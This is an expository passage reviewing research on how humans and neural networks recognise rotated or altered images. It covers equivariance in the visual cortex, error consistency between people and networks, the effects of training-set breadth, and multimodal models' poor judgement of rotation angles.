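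Human vision has a similar problem with mirror images. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* notes that people confuse b with d more often than b with p, and that children learning to read often confuse b with d. Ignoring the difference between left and right is harmless for most objects, but it makes some letters hard to tell apart.

### Invariant or equivariant brains?

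People can recognise a bird and also say which way up it is, so their brains must keep information about orientation. A group of neurons can provide both if its activity is equivariant. For example, four neurons might respond to an object with strengths 4, 3, 3 and 3, and to the same object after a quarter turn with strengths 3, 4, 3 and 3. The two patterns are almost the same, which makes the object easy to recognise, but the position of the 4 still gives its orientation.

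*Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"* contains recordings that can be used to test this idea. Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) showed three mice 2,760 pictures of 92 objects, each in 15 orientations and two views. They recorded from large numbers of neurons in the visual cortex using calcium imaging, which makes active neurons light up under a microscope.

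Activity in four visual areas of the mouse cortex was both invariant and tuned, meaning it also varied with orientation, and it became more invariant in higher areas. *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations*, an earlier version of the study, explains this combination through equivariance. Common CNNs also became more invariant in later layers, but they were not equivariant to rotation. On this evidence, a network that keeps track of orientation and gradually becomes more invariant resembles the mouse cortex more closely than an ordinary CNN.

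*A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* describes a network that applies each filter in several orientations. The network predicted the responses of 6,000 neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex better than an ordinary CNN with the same number of feature maps.

Whether this extends to primates is less certain. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, recorded from 29 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of one monkey while it looked at 20 objects from 50 viewpoints. They searched for the combination of neural signals that was closest to equivariant. It did better than chance, but no better than the pixels of the pictures or a late layer of AlexNet. The study tested rotation in three dimensions, so it doesn't contradict the results from mice. It may also have missed equivariance that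 appears only in larger groups of neurons.

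## When accuracy matches, are the mistakes the same?

Training or design can raise a CNN's accuracy on altered pictures to a person's level, but in most tests the two still fail on different pictures. Two people tend to get the same pictures wrong, and so do two CNNs, but a person and a CNN often share only slightly more mistakes than expected by chance.

### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures this. Suppose two observers classify the same pictures with accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

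expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed agreement is the share of pictures on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency compares the two:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

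For example, in Jérémie and Perrinet's results on the pictures of Serre and colleagues, people scored 0.80 and VGG16 retrained with AutoAugment scored 0.88, so the expected agreement is 0.704 + 0.024 = 0.728. Jérémie and Perrinet report a correspondence of 0.84 between the network and people. If this means overall agreement, κ is 0.112 / 0.272, or about 0.41.

On 1,200 pictures, people made 240 mistakes (20%) and the network made 144 (12%). An agreement of 0.84 would mean that both were wrong on 96 of the same pictures, compared with about 29 expected by chance.

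However, the κ of 0.41 is only an illustration. The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.84 is the overall agreement. The researchers also averaged the human answers over observers, which removes individual slips, so the pooled answers may be more accurate than a typical person's. If the pooled answers were right on 88% of the pictures, the expected agreement would rise to 0.789 and κ would fall to 0.24.

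The accuracies also limit how high κ can be. Even if people had missed every picture the retrained network missed, κ would be 0.71. For VGG16 without retraining, which scored 0.95 on these pictures, the limit is 0.35. Retraining can therefore raise κ just by lowering the network's accuracy toward the human score.

### People agree with people, networks with networks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare people with networks. They adapted Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to check whether two people give the same ratings. They reasoned that two systems that work the same way should find the same pictures difficult. A κ of zero is therefore evidence against a shared method, but a high κ doesn't prove one, since different methods can give the same results, as when two sorting programs return the same list by different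 steps.

The researchers compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. In each of three experiments, ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 everyday categories. One experiment used silhouettes, another used line drawings, and the third used pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops. At the time, it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict neural activity in primates. The table shows the results for the pictures with mismatched textures.

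| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's feedback loops did not make its mistakes more like people's. This weakens the idea that VGG16 differs from people mainly because it lacks feedback, although other kinds of feedback might make a network's mistakes more humanlike.

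These pictures were likely to produce low agreement because people rely more on shape and ImageNet-trained CNNs rely more on texture. But κ between people and CNNs was also close to zero on line drawings, which have almost no texture. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on the other two kinds of pictures.

The CNNs agreed with one another more than people did in all three experiments, even when their designs differed. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have very different numbers of layers, reached a κ of 0.793. All 16 CNNs were trained on ImageNet, which may explain some of this agreement. People also have lapses of attention, which lower the agreement between them, whereas a trained CNN normally gives the same answer when shown the same picture again.

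### Pictures sorted by human difficulty

A comparison of mistakes also depends on how difficult the pictures are, since very easy pictures produce few mistakes and unrecognisable ones produce only guesses. Blur, noise and rotation have no common scale, so experimenters cannot match their difficulty by using the same strength of each.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used people's accuracy as the common scale. They reanalysed existing answers to the same 16-category task, covering 65 combinations of type and strength of alteration, with four people for each. Their score for a combination is

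Δ = (l_altered − l_unaltered) / s,

where l is the average log-odds of a correct answer and s is the standard deviation of the log-odds on unaltered pictures. The unaltered pictures had an average of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. For example, people scored 78.5% on quarter turns in the rotation experiment from 2018. That has log-odds of 1.30, so Δ is about −3.

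A statistical model sorted the scores into four groups, which the researchers call reference, near, far and extreme according to how far people's accuracy fell below its level on unaltered pictures. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out when ranking networks.

Rotating pictures by a half turn reliably lowered people's accuracy, while the effect of a quarter turn narrowly missed the study's strict threshold. The unaltered pictures appear to include grayscale ones, so the study doesn't test the effect of removing colour.

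Xu and colleagues then compared people with 31 networks. These were CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models (which learn from pictures paired with text). Besides κ, they used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers chose the same wrong category, beyond chance, on pictures that both got wrong. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a bottle, κ counts this as agreement, but misclassification agreement does not. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so this difference disappears.

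For each network, the researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result by the average for two people. They then ranked the networks separately for the near and far groups:

| Difficulty for people | Ranking of network types by agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Near | vision-language models and CNNs above vision transformers |
| Far | vision-language models and vision transformers above CNNs |

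No network agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. With heavy blur or noise, the κ between CNNs and people fell almost to zero. A CNN whose mistakes are fairly similar to people's on mildly altered pictures may therefore make very different mistakes when the alteration is stronger.

The vision transformers made the least human-like mistakes in the near group, even though they were often at least as accurate as the other networks.

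It is unclear how much of the ranking is due to the networks' design. The vision-language models also differed in training data and training task, and the study counts EfficientNet, which is a CNN, among the vision transformers. With only four people per combination, the human baseline is also uncertain.

### Objects in unusual poses

People and networks can also reach the same accuracy if people have very little time. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models of 51 objects, such as a violin, a corkscrew and a stretcher. They rotated each object at random about all three axes, so most pictures involved rotation in depth. The pictures had no background that could help identify the objects.

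Observers chose between two labels for each picture, so chance accuracy was 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, with a flickering mask immediately after each picture. In another test, people could look for as long as they liked and took two seconds on average.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
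| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The five classifiers included CNNs and vision transformers. The last two rows show vision-language models from 2024. Gemini nearly matched people who had unlimited time, but both made too few mistakes to usefully compare which pictures they got wrong.

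At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the image classifiers on unusual poses, but they made different mistakes. The researchers had chosen about half of these poses because another network, EfficientNet, recognised them, and the rest because it did not. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others, while people did about equally well on both. Error consistency was also higher among the networks than between networks and people.

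Ollikka and colleagues chose the pictures in a way that exaggerates the networks' weakness. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but poses it had failed on made up 45 of the 96 unusual poses in the test. If they had made up 14.5%, the five classifiers' average accuracy would have been roughly 76%. The wrong label was also EfficientNet's mistaken answer, which is likely to mislead similar networks. Even so, the best of the five scored only 82% on the poses EfficientNet recognised, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

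The researchers suggest that people rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks. People often failed to recognise a jellyfish that all the networks identified correctly, possibly because 40 milliseconds is too short to see the pattern on its body. These are interpretations of individual pictures, and testing them would require changing the objects' textures without changing their structure.

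Extra time may help people because a mask after only 40 milliseconds disrupts feedback, or because they need longer to take in fine detail.

This is consistent with the finding that people can quickly spot turned animals. Most of these objects were turned in depth, which makes them harder to recognize, especially when an object's long axis points towards the viewer. The test also required people to choose between two specific labels. Still, a few pictures, including one of a parachute, were difficult even though the object was turned only in the plane of the picture.

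Errors on objects rotated in depth are also harder to fix through training. Ollikka and colleagues report earlier results in which networks trained on rotated pictures did well on pictures rotated in the plane but still struggled with rotation in depth. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that training for such poses would require a very large number of new pictures.

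### One-way confusions

People and networks also differ in which categories they confuse. A network might label 10% of dog pictures as cats but only 4% of cat pictures as dogs, a difference of six percentage points. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* measured this difference for all 120 pairs of the 16 categories, using the 2018 data on twelve alterations.

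| Observer | Pairs with a difference | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 points |
| All networks | 54% | 14.1 points |
| Networks trained on one alteration | 50% | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise-like alterations | 58% | 2.5 points |

People's differences were smaller than the networks' and spread across more pairs. The networks' mistakes tended to fall into a few categories, which varied with the alteration. For example, ResNet-152 called almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

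Training on a single alteration or on noise-like mixtures made the differences small, but they were spread over fewer pairs than in people. This may be partly because these networks were more accurate than people and so made fewer mistakes.

The size of the differences is better evidence than the number of pairs. Even tiny differences counted, so a few random slips by people could add many pairs. Each person's average difference was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 points for the standard CNNs and a further group of networks trained on distorted pictures.

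A high error consistency doesn't guarantee human-like confusions either. In a further analysis of the networks that rank as most human-like on error consistency, the researchers found differences between the two directions in about half of the pairs, compared with 92% for people.

### Pictures designed to divide networks

Another way to make networks more robust is adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained this way also classify pictures as people do.

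The researchers compared two CNNs and two vision transformers in pairs. For each picture, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two networks gave the picture different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". The researchers made 1,008 of these pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and only one could match a person's choice. However, none of the four stood out. In a simulation, a network that classified the pictures as people do would have matched about 86% to 88% of their choices.

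The networks did better on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree, matching 64.6% to 72.0% of people's choices. Another 17 adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, so the 17 networks' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with each other.

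These percentages probably understate how often the networks would agree with people on ordinary photographs, because the researchers made the pictures to expose disagreements. The networks least affected by tiny changes agreed with people no more than the others did.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, examined which changes to a picture have little effect on a network's output. They started with a picture that strongly activated one of a ResNet-50's outputs, such as "cup". They then used a search program to look for pictures that differed from it as much as possible at a chosen stage of the network but still activated the same output. Maximizing the difference at the pixel stage mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in later layers changed texture and pose.

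The researchers asked 25 people to identify the resulting pictures from 12 options. When the program made the changes in deep layers, people found the pictures harder to recognise if the network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but easier if it was an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring a network closer to people for simple changes to the pixels, but not for more complex ones. A network may also tolerate changes of texture or pose that make an object unrecognisable to people.

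### Are CNNs good models of human vision?

Researchers disagree about what such comparisons show about the brain. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that accuracy and benchmark scores are weak evidence that a network and human vision share the same mechanisms. A network can predict people's answers while using different information from them. Xu and colleagues point out that shape and texture usually go together in pictures, so a network that relies on texture can often give the same answer as a person who relies on shape.

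CORnet-S led a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual system, yet its error consistency with people was no higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

A counterargument is that these networks still predict much of human behaviour. Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that the same kinds of variation were difficult for people and for CNNs. Reznik and colleagues cite studies in which pictures designed to control the responses of adversarially trained networks also influenced people's answers. Even on pictures that Reznik and colleagues had designed to make such networks disagree, the 17 other networks agreed with people more often than expected by chance.

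Both sides are partly right, because CNNs are better at predicting which kinds of pictures people find difficult than which individual pictures they get wrong. Predicting individual mistakes is hard, and even two people reached a κ of only 0.331 on the pictures with mismatched textures. We shouldn't expect a network to do much better than that, but ResNet-50's κ was 0.068, about a fifth as high.

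A CNN may be good enough to predict how much accuracy people lose when pictures are turned. But matching people's accuracy is not enough to explain how they recognise the turned pictures, because very different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy. For example, VGG16 retrained on altered pictures, a network with log-polar input and a network that rotates its internal representation can all stay accurate at many angles. To find out which of them, if any, resembles human vision, researchers would need to give people and networks the same turned pictures, record each person's answers separately, and vary shape and texture independently.

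## Do larger training sets teach networks to generalise?

Networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures usually lose less accuracy on altered pictures than networks trained on ImageNet, and the best of them are now more accurate than people who see each picture only briefly. Researchers disagree about whether this is because a larger training set teaches a network something general about objects or because it contains more of the kinds of pictures that used to count as unusual. The evidence so far favours the second explanation, although the clearest experiment removed drawings and paintings from the training set, not rotated photographs.

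### What a low training error guarantees

Write P(x) for how often the picture x occurs in the training distribution, and e(x) for a network's error on it, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The network's error rate on new pictures from that distribution is

E_P = Σ P(x) e(x).

If the training distribution contains no upside-down pictures, a network's answers on them don't affect its expected error over that distribution. Two networks can therefore have the same expected error and still give different answers on every upside-down picture.

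Now suppose the test pictures follow another distribution, Q, such as photographs turned by 90 degrees. If no picture is more than c times as frequent in Q as in P, then

E_Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ c Σ P(x) e(x) = c E_P.

If one training picture in a thousand is turned, and the turned pictures otherwise resemble the test pictures, c is 1,000. A network with an error rate of 0.005% on the training distribution would then be wrong on at most 5% of turned pictures. The best result in the ImageNet contest was a far higher error rate, 2.25%, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it uninformative. If no training picture is turned, there is no guarantee.

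A network may still do well on new kinds of pictures, although this isn't guaranteed. VGG16 recognised most rotated animals before any retraining because its filters happened to respond to enough of their features. Such success depends on the network's design and on how closely the new pictures resemble those it was trained on.

A larger training set can contain more pictures from the same distribution or pictures from a broader one. Adding pictures from the same distribution helps with rare kinds. If one picture in a thousand is rotated, ImageNet's training set contains about 1,280 rotated pictures, or little more than one per label, while a collection of 400 million contains 400,000. But a kind of picture that never occurs in the distribution will be missing from a collection of any size.

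### Rules that happen to fit

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. GoogLeNet's reliance on the colour of lifeboats is an example. They suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones, since psychologists and educators are familiar with similar problems. For instance, a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers can pass without understanding the subject.

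*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test pictures but behave differently on others.

Suppose every lifeboat in the training set is orange and has the same kind of hull. One network recognises lifeboats by their colour and another by their hull. Both have the same loss, so which one training produces may depend on the random starting weights, or on which feature is easier to learn. Only the network that uses colour fails on gray pictures, and a test with ordinary photographs would not reveal this. Fawzi and Frossard's classifiers fit this description, since they had similar accuracy but tolerated different amounts of rotation and shifting.

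### From one million pictures to a billion

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures to test how much larger training sets help. Twelve sets, including those on rotation and grayscale, came from the 2018 experiments. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs in the style of paintings, and pictures with mismatched textures.

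In the 2018 study, different people saw different pictures, so the researchers could not check whether people and networks failed on the same ones. In the new study, all observers in an experiment saw the same pictures, again for 200 milliseconds followed by a mask. In total, 90 people gave 85,120 answers. The rotation and grayscale experiments had only four observers each, but each observer classified 1,280 pictures.

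The table shows some of the networks' average results over all 17 sets.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M version | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
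| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. Noisy Student is a CNN trained largely on labels produced by another network.

The three versions of ResNet-50 have similar designs. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 14 million pictures raised accuracy by 9.5 points, while increasing it further to 940 million added only 2.3. The comparison is rough because the training procedures also differed. Across all 52 networks, training set size clearly predicted accuracy on altered pictures, but whether a network was a transformer or a CNN did not by itself. Design can still matter in individual cases, since the ViT-L trained on 1 million pictures beat the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million.

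Rotation and grayscale were among the twelve alterations on which the best networks were more accurate than people. People might have done better with more than 200 milliseconds to look at each picture. Adversarially trained networks, which are trained to resist tiny changes to a picture, were an exception to the progress on rotation, and their accuracy fell by 50% after a quarter turn. The more strongly Geirhos and colleagues' networks had been trained this way, the worse they performed on larger changes.

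The more accurate networks were closer to people in which pictures they got wrong on the other five alterations (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, mismatched textures and blur), but not on these twelve, which include turned and gray pictures. Noisy Student is the clearest case, with the highest accuracy in the study but one of the lower error consistencies. Its low consistency may be partly due to its large lead over people in accuracy.

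### Networks since 2021

The group also published its tests as a software package, *modelvshuman*, with a public ranking. In May 2024, three versions of ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on 4 billion pictures, were near the top. The most accurate scored 83.7%, less than a percentage point above Noisy Student. The highest error consistency among the three was 0.281, the same as CLIP's, which was trained on a tenth as many pictures.

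Researchers still use these tests. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports accuracy and error consistency on them. But there seem to be no published scores for the leading multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 that separate out the rotated and gray pictures. The closest recent evidence is a study by Xu and colleagues, in which even vision-language models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

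The older tests may also no longer measure generalisation in networks trained on web pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that CLIP had probably trained on many gray and low-contrast pictures, so its score on gray pictures may only reflect familiarity. To avoid this problem, *LAION-C* (2025) introduces distortions that should be unexpected even for such networks. The best networks matched or beat people on these too. Error consistency between people and networks varied from 0 to 0.4, and *LAION-C* concludes that higher accuracy now makes networks less human-like.

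This is evidence that web-scale networks can handle some distortions they have not trained on, but not that they can handle every new kind of picture.

### Few labels or few kinds of picture?

A network's training can be "narrow" because it uses few or overly specialised labels, or because it includes few kinds of picture. Jérémie and Perrinet blame the specialised labels, but their results, like those of Engstrom and colleagues, suggest that the pictures are the cause. In both studies, changing the training pictures without changing the labels made networks more tolerant of rotation.

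Geirhos and colleagues ran the reverse experiment while trying to explain CLIP's success, changing the labels and keeping the pictures. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so they suspected that better labels might help. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million pictures, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's most probable label for each picture and another on its probabilities for all labels. Neither was more robust than a standard ResNet-50. The new labels still came from ImageNet's list of 1,000, so the experiment did not test whether a wider variety of labels would help.

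Some networks in the study had learned their features without labels, for example by being trained to give similar responses to two altered versions of one photograph. Most of these self-supervised networks were about as fragile as networks trained with labels.

Three networks trained with a method called SimCLR did better on noise, low contrast and pictures reduced to fine detail. SimCLR randomly crops, flips, blurs and distorts the colours of its training pictures. Networks trained on labelled pictures with the same alterations did just as well, so the improvement came from the alterations. They also helped with kinds of damage that the networks had not trained on, which is a wider benefit than most experiments with a single alteration have found.

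Training pictures also affect which mistakes a network makes. The next table shows the error consistency of a standard ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings.

| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting styles | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Mismatched textures |
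|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training pictures altered the networks' mistakes more than changing their design did, although the difference was small on silhouettes. So although many rules could in principle achieve a low loss, networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn similar ones. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that these networks exploit the same shortcuts.

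If this is right, a network that cannot use some of those shortcuts should make different mistakes. One test of this used BagNet-9, a CNN that can use only tiny patches of a picture. On all five sets, BagNet-9 agreed less with ResNet-50 than a vision transformer did, though only slightly less on mismatched textures. BagNet-9 is probably less accurate, which would itself lower its error consistency.

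For rotation and colour, the evidence mostly points to the narrow range of training pictures as the cause of networks' errors. Labels also matter, because they determine which differences a network has to detect and how serious a confusion is. But a network can learn to tolerate rotation even when its labels are as specific as "Tibetan terrier" rather than "animal".

### Taking drawings out of the web

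If web-scale networks are robust because their training sets are broad, removing one kind of picture from those sets should make the networks worse at that kind, even if the number of pictures stays the same. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a test of this with artistic renditions such as drawings and paintings.

The pictures came from LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures. The researchers assembled one set of about 57 million natural pictures and another of about 16 million renditions. They trained a CLIP network on natural pictures alone and compared it with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, of which an estimated 8 to 14% were renditions.

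CLIP generalised significantly worse without renditions in its training set, at every training-set size the researchers compared. They then replaced millions of natural pictures with renditions while keeping the total number of pictures the same, and found that CLIP's ability to recognise renditions depended largely on having trained on them.

The result also suggests another explanation for the earlier finding that some networks trained on large collections, including CLIP, made mistakes on sketches that were nearly as human-like as another person's. These networks may have seen many similar pictures in training, rather than learned a more human way of recognising objects because their training sets were large. The original LAION collection contained many renditions, and OpenAI's own training pictures, which also came from the web, probably did too.

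Rotation might work differently, because it changes the direction of every edge, while a drawing of a dog keeps the dog's outline upright. A comparable experiment would remove rotated pictures from a web collection, train one network on the rest and another on an equally large sample that includes them, and test both on rotated photographs.

For single alterations that are reasonably common on the web, it arguably makes no practical difference whether a network generalises or has already seen something similar, because a broad enough training set will leave few such pictures new to it. The argument is weaker for combinations of alterations. Ten alterations that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, most of which would be rare in any collection.

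### People also learn from broad data

Another defence of large training sets is that people learn from them too. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and moves their eyes about three times a second gets some 170,000 glimpses a day, or 63 million a year. By this count, a seven-year-old has had more glimpses than CLIP had training pictures. Many of those glimpses are in poor light, with the head tilted, or of a toy held upside down. A network trained on ImageNet has seen very little by this standard, so comparing it with an adult measures differences in experience as much as differences in how they learn.

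The calculation exaggerates how varied human experience is, since most of a child's glimpses show the same few rooms and people. Few of those glimpses come with a name for what is in view. Hardly anyone has seen many upside-down lions, yet people recognise them easily. But people's trouble with upside-down faces suggests that experience limits human vision too. Researchers cannot remove all drawings or all tilted objects from a person's past as they can from LAION, so it is hard to say how much of human robustness comes from broad experience.

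Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that broad data has made networks as accurate as people without making them work like people. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted how neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex respond to pictures. This held up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well.

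A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural pictures, showed the same reversal. The researchers compared hundreds of networks, of which 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate than people. EVA-02, one of the most accurate, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

For a third comparison, people marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers then computed which pixels most influenced each network's answer. The best match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in people's maps. More accurate networks relied more on other things, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

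These results do not show that larger training sets cause the decline. Among the more accurate networks, neither the training pictures, the number of weights nor the type of design explained how well a network matched the neurons. The comparisons also do not test rotation, and a network can reliably recognise rotated objects from features that people do not use.

When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting how neurons respond. Rather than concluding that networks are unsuitable as models of vision, they propose training them on data closer to what animals and people experience, which is in line with *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023). It is not yet known whether such training would also make networks tolerate rotation as people do.

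### Naming a turned object and judging its angle

Multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, have some of the broadest training data of all. How to interpret their reported failures on rotated pictures depends on the task. The correct answer stays the same under rotation when the task is to name an object, such as a dog, but changes when the task is to estimate how far the picture has been turned. A model whose internal representation was fully invariant to rotation could name turned objects as accurately as upright ones, but could not tell the angle.

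The models have named objects fairly well, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did when Ollikka and colleagues tested it on objects in unusual poses, but they have been much worse at judging angles.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked models to choose the angle. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results on 50 of the harder photographs, without special prompting.

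| Observer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |

The human scores come from three computer science students, one of them an author of the study. The researchers also discarded photographs that at least two of the students got wrong. This favours people, but it removed only two photographs.

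A model that could recognise sideways pictures but not tell which way they had been turned would score about 50% at both 90 and 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all averaged 45 to 50%. Confusing the two directions is only part of the explanation, though, because GPT-5 was right on 78 of 100 pictures when it only had to choose between them. With all four options, it also confused sideways pictures with upright and upside-down ones.

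Some mistakes come from how a model names the angle. A quarter turn anticlockwise is the same as three quarter turns clockwise, but GPT-4o treated them as different rotations in one written explanation. Naming is unlikely to explain every mistake, because showing Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, up to 40 pictures with their correct angles did not consistently improve its results.

The models' strengths can partly make up for this weakness. Niu and colleagues turned each test picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model how far each version was turned, subtracted the extra turn from each answer, and took the most common result. For example, a picture turned by 270 degrees becomes upright after a further 90. If the model then answers 0, subtracting 90 gives −90, which is the same as 270. One of the four versions is always upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o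 was good at recognising both. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%.

Training Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs at the four angles improved its accuracy only on upside-down pictures, from 5% to about 80%. At 90 and 270 degrees, the model kept gaining accuracy at one angle while losing it at the other. Seeing pictures at every angle therefore isn't always enough for a model to learn to tell the angles apart, at least with this amount of training.

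*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) more directly separates recognising the result of a rotation from predicting it. Its test includes pictures of text and their rotated versions. Many models could read both versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when they were given only the original and had to predict what it would show after rotation.

Models also often misjudge how far an object has rotated in depth. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, showed 12 models pairs of photographs of household products on a turntable. On average, the models correctly identified whether an object had turned 87.8% of the time, but whether the turn was small, medium or large only 40.5% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3% on the second question, and people scored 88.9%. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 53.1% on it. Newer models exist, so these scores may be out of date.

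People also found it difficult to choose the exact angle from nine options. They were right 56.5% of the time, but they mostly confused neighbouring angles such as 30 and 45 degrees. Three open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time. They gave these answers even more often without the pictures, which suggests that they were mostly repeating angles common in text.

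Still, the models retained some information about the angle. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers from which each of the three models produces its answer. It distinguished small, medium and large turns considerably better than the model's own answers did. When they used a similar method to extract rough information about the turn and gave it back to the models as text, average accuracy on the test's eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points.
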